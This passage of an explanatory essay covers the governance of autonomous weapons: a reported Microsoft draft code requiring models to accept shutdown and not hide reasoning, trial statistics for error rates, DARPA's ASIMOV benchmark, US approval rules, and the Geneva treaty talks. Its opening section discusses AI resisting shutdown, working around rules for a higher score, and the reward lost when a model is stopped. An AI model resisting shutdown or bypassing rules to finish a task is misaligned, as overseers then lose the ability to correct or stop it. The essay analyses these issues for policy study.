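Some developers' rules now require their models to accept shutdown. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft forbids models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Models may not expand their goals on their own, and any sub-agents they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*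 (Bishop, 2026) adds that the draft bars models from hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

The last rule covers the drone in Hamilton's story. If the operator refused permission, the drone would have to come home with the missile site still standing and accept the lower score. The shutdown rule also differs from the off-switch game because it makes no exception for an operator who errs more than 2% of the time. A robot that obeys a mistaken order to stop may leave a soldier without cover, and an army that adopted the rule would have to accept that risk to be able to stop a robot that is confidently wrong.

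The draft is a statement of intent for commercial models and does not set requirements for weapons. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it was published, and planned to issue a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027. Developers would then have to train models to follow the sentence about shutdown. If they also reward a model for finishing tasks, it will still lose reward each time it is stopped, and the written rule will have to outweigh that loss.

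## Testing, approval and the choice between limits and a ban

A written rule that a robot must accept shutdown is worth little unless somebody has shown that the robot obeys it. The same is true of rules about surrender, hospitals and children. Testers can run the robot through trials and count its mistakes, but they need a very large number of trials to rule out a rare mistake.

### What a clean record proves

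Suppose testers load a robot's gun with blanks and send it past n actors playing civilians, and it never fires at one. Its true rate of wrongful attacks, p, could still be above zero, because a robot that rarely makes mistakes may simply not have made one yet. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Testers usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. When n is large, this rules out any rate above about **3 ÷ n**, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, and more if the robot makes mistakes along the way:

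| Wrongful attacks during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | About 77,500 |

At 20 minutes each, 30,000 trials take 10,000 hours, or 100 days at ten sites that each run for ten hours a day. An army could do that for a major weapon, provided nobody changed the software during the trials.

A robot that meets the standard may still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. Developers therefore need either a robot much better than the standard or a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

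Testers also have to decide what to measure the error rate against. In 2003, Patriot batteries had a tiny error rate per flight but a large one per engagement. An infantry robot would also encounter far more people than a Patriot battery encounters aircraft. If an army fields 1,000 robots and each encounters 50 civilians a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters means five wrongful attacks every day.

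The trials may also be less independent than they seem. Suppose testers run the robot down each of 300 streets 100 times. If its mistakes depend entirely on the street, for example because the software takes a mural there for a gunman, the testers have really run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1%. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but they all share the simulator's errors, such as civilians who always run from gunfire.

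Even 30,000 varied trials measure the robot's error rate only in conditions like those tested. Suppose the robot wrongly attacks 1 civilian in 10,000 in familiar conditions, but 1 in 10 when the enemy combines smoke and decoys in a way the testers never tried. If 1 encounter in 100 is like this, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. An enemy who wants the robot to kill civilians or waste its ammunition can make such encounters more common.

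The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires confidence that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". One way to test this is to pay a team to make the robot fail, and let the team study each attempt before planning the next. The rule of three does not apply to such a test, because the team chooses the hardest cases instead of a representative sample. The test is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they will occur, so an army also needs tests that use a representative sample.

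The directive also requires engineers to retest changed software and to show that they can reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly. These demands conflict because an engineer might write a fix in a day, but repeating the full test would take another 100 days. Testers could concentrate on what the fix changed, but that is hard to identify in a neural network.

### DARPA's attempt to score ethics

A count of mistakes does not account for how hard each trial was, and a robot may do well on an empty road but badly in a market. In 2024 DARPA launched ASIMOV, a programme to measure both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to act in it. The programme does not build weapons.

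DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors must break each principle down into things testers can observe, such as whether the weapon checked a no-strike list, estimated collateral damage or had an alternative to attacking. Each principle then gets its own readiness level, similar to the levels engineers use to describe how mature a technology is, so a robot might score 8 for "equitable" and 3 for "governable".

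Reporting the levels separately is sensible, because good record-keeping should not make up for a missing off switch. But somebody still has to decide how much each observation counts within a level. The categories also overlap. DARPA's table of examples puts the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", while the directive puts it under "governable".

Contractors build simulators that generate camera, infrared, laser and radar data to vary the difficulty. They begin with simple tasks, such as recognising particular combatants, then make them harder by adding more forces, cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or introducing deception. The second phase may include perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack. DARPA let the contractors design the scale of difficulty.

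DARPA set three targets, all of which grade the benchmark, not the weapons:

| Measure | Meaning | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of cases the benchmark can score correctly | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How often it still gives the right level when testers vary a case slightly | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut its inputs while keeping most of its coverage | None | Not yet set |

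A benchmark that barely met the first repeatability target would give the wrong level in almost one in three slightly varied cases. That error rate is acceptable for research but far too high for deciding whether to send a robot into a town.

A more basic limitation is that DARPA wants to measure how a weapon reasons about an attack, not how well its software detects and classifies objects. A robot that mistakes a hoe for a rifle and then applies every rule might get a good score for its reasoning. Testers must also be able to inspect the intermediate steps of a decision. This suits a program like Arkin's governor better than a large neural network, and DARPA chose open-source or otherwise transparent algorithms for the first tests.

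DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. A government team checks their work, which matters because several of them belong to the arms industry. A separate group advises on ethics, law and social effects. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

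The plan had two 12-month phases. If work began when DARPA announced the contracts and both phases went ahead, the programme would finish around the end of 2026. Its web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, describes the aims but gives no scores for a benchmark or a weapon.

### Who has to approve the robot

In the United States, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The procedure comes from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. Under the 2023 text, a robot that selects human targets would go through these steps:

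1. **Before formal development,** the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the design. They check that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people who are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. **Before fielding,** the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review the robot again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They now need test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.
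3. **After a substantial change** to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, the robot needs both approvals again if the change takes it outside what officials originally approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against materiel (equipment such as missiles and drones), or autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. No exemption covers a lethal autonomous weapon meant to select people. A robot with a supervised gun could therefore defend itself against an incoming drone without senior review, but would need the review if it were also meant to find and shoot the drone's pilot.

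An army might try to avoid the review by calling the robot semi-autonomous. The directive makes this harder by excluding "a general class of targets" from its definition of a specific target group. An operator could perhaps select the six soldiers in one trench, but not a category such as armed men in the village. A weapon with an autonomous mode also needs review, even if its crew normally uses the semi-autonomous one.

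The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so those presumably still apply. The directive also makes an official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not set any, so reviewers could approve a robot after 300 trials without a failure or require 30,000.

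### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a law would protect the review process better. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which it finished marking up on 10 June 2026, would write the existing process into law, according to Liang. The bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

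The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. It tries to define the phrase by listing requirements for a weapon, including human supervision and records of the data and logic it uses to choose targets. Those records would help investigators tell a bad label from a bad objective. But the list doesn't settle how specific the human judgement must be. For example, an officer who approves an attack on a whole village at dawn has exercised some judgement, but hasn't judged whether to attack a particular man who walks out of a doorway at noon.

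The bill would also create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful when the worst mistakes are rare. If robots aim at civilians and then hold fire 100 times for every civilian they shoot, engineers can find the fault much sooner by studying the near misses. But the testing office that would check these weapons may have fewer people, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

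The Pentagon is reorganising to field such weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

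Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The idea has some support there, since the Senate committee's draft recommends a robotics and autonomous systems command. But according to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and at scale. The directive's reviews still apply, and a single headquarters could make testing more consistent by collecting every unit's failures in one place. It could also pressure testers to approve a weapon before a deadline, particularly if its success is measured by how many weapons it delivers.

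### Legal review of a weapon that learns

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews, including reviews of modified weapons.

When government lawyers review a new weapon, they first ask whether a treaty bans it outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge it by its normal or expected use, since a soldier could misuse almost any weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions doesn't require it to publish the results or let outsiders check them.

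A rifle is fairly easy to review because a soldier decides whom to shoot. In an autonomous robot, software makes that decision, so the lawyers must examine the software too. They need to know how often and in which surroundings it mistakes civilians for fighters, and whether it can recognise surrender. The legal review therefore depends on the same tests as the engineers' approval, and is subject to the same limits.

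Learning makes legal review harder because the weapon can change after lawyers approve it. Suppose they approve a robot that mistakes 1 farmer in 1,000 for a fighter. The enemy then starts wearing farmers' clothes, and engineers retrain the software to catch more fighters in disguise. The robot now mistakes 1 farmer in 50 for a fighter, 20 times the earlier rate, even though its gun, wheels and cameras are the same.

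The Protocol does not specify how much software has to change before a weapon counts as new. The safest approach is to freeze the software after the review and allow updates only after lawyers have seen new test results. But frozen software gradually goes out of date, and commanders under attack will want the latest version immediately. Robots that keep learning in the field are the hardest case, because after a month each may behave differently and none may match the one the lawyers reviewed.

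Engineers could make the review manageable by limiting what may change. For example, they could let a robot learn which roads are muddy but lock the software that classifies people. They would still need to test this separation, because a new route might take the robot into a crowded market that the original review did not consider.

### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

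The states gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The group will recommend one when it finishes drafting, but any state could then block a binding text. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

Many governments had wanted more. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 alone. The chair of the relevant committee then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of two years. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says in a headline that 98 states support a binding instrument, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting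 or open to negotiating one.

The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Before the conference, the United States had wanted five years of work on a non-binding agreement, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the last night from the point of view of someone who favours a treaty:

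- On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
- Later drafts replaced the protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

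The result of the Geneva talks is a small step. The group now has a deadline and must produce a text, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block one. The Swiss foreign ministry rated the result more highly, calling it a "significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia. But neither country joined the mine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared an invasion. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to include the United States and Russia, and could lose members that feel threatened.

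### A ban on targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or understand. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on their targets, location and operating time. The ICRC regretted that the Geneva conference had not agreed to start negotiations on binding rules (ICRC, 2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

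The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and partly on a practical problem. Such a weapon must recognise when a soldier has surrendered or is otherwise out of the fight, whereas an incoming missile remains a valid target until it hits something. A ban would avoid relying on machines for this judgement while still allowing missile defences. It would also be close to the distinction in the US directive, which exempts lethal autonomous weapons from senior review only if they target materiel.

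A fully autonomous infantry robot could not do its main job under such a ban. An army could still use ground robots to carry supplies, shoot down drones or fire at a person an operator had selected.

The ban would not prevent every killing by an autonomous weapon. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, not people. Weapons that attack vehicles also kill the people inside. The ICRC's proposed limits on where and when other autonomous weapons may operate are therefore as important as the ban.

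Governments would also find it hard to check whether others were complying. An inspector can count missiles, but a robot that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Secure records of who approved each shot would help, if armies agreed to keep them and let outsiders see them. A ban could still discourage companies from openly selling robots that fire without approval, and armies from training with them.

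### Relying on existing law

Russia, the United States and Israel maintain that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to Kommersant. The best argument for this view is that the law already applies to any weapon. A commander who sends a robot into a crowded market without good reason to think it can recognise civilians has broken the rules on precautions, whether or not a treaty mentions robots. The law also prohibits any weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target.

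Supporters of existing law can also argue that a ban might prohibit a robot that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Software changes faster than treaties, so a definition written in 2028 might fail to cover the weapons of 2035, or might cover harmless ones. And if only law-abiding armies observe the ban, their soldiers may face enemy robots without robots of their own. Jurist reports that Russia also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

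These are good objections to a badly written treaty, but weaker reasons to have no new rules at all. Most governments at the conference argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, and those laws do have gaps. They require feasible precautions, but they don't specify how many trials a robot must pass, how long it may operate without a radio link or when retraining requires another legal review. A commander and a court could disagree about all three after a civilian is dead. The possibility of a safer robot is a reason to make a ban reviewable, but it is a weak reason to allow the existing kind until somebody demonstrates a safer one.

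Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. A treaty could borrow the 1-in-1,000 limit from the rules on mines and require that no more than one robot in 1,000 can still fire after its permission expires. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show compliance, which would take only a few weeks. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a test for recognising surrender, because they would first have to agree on what a surrendering soldier looks like.
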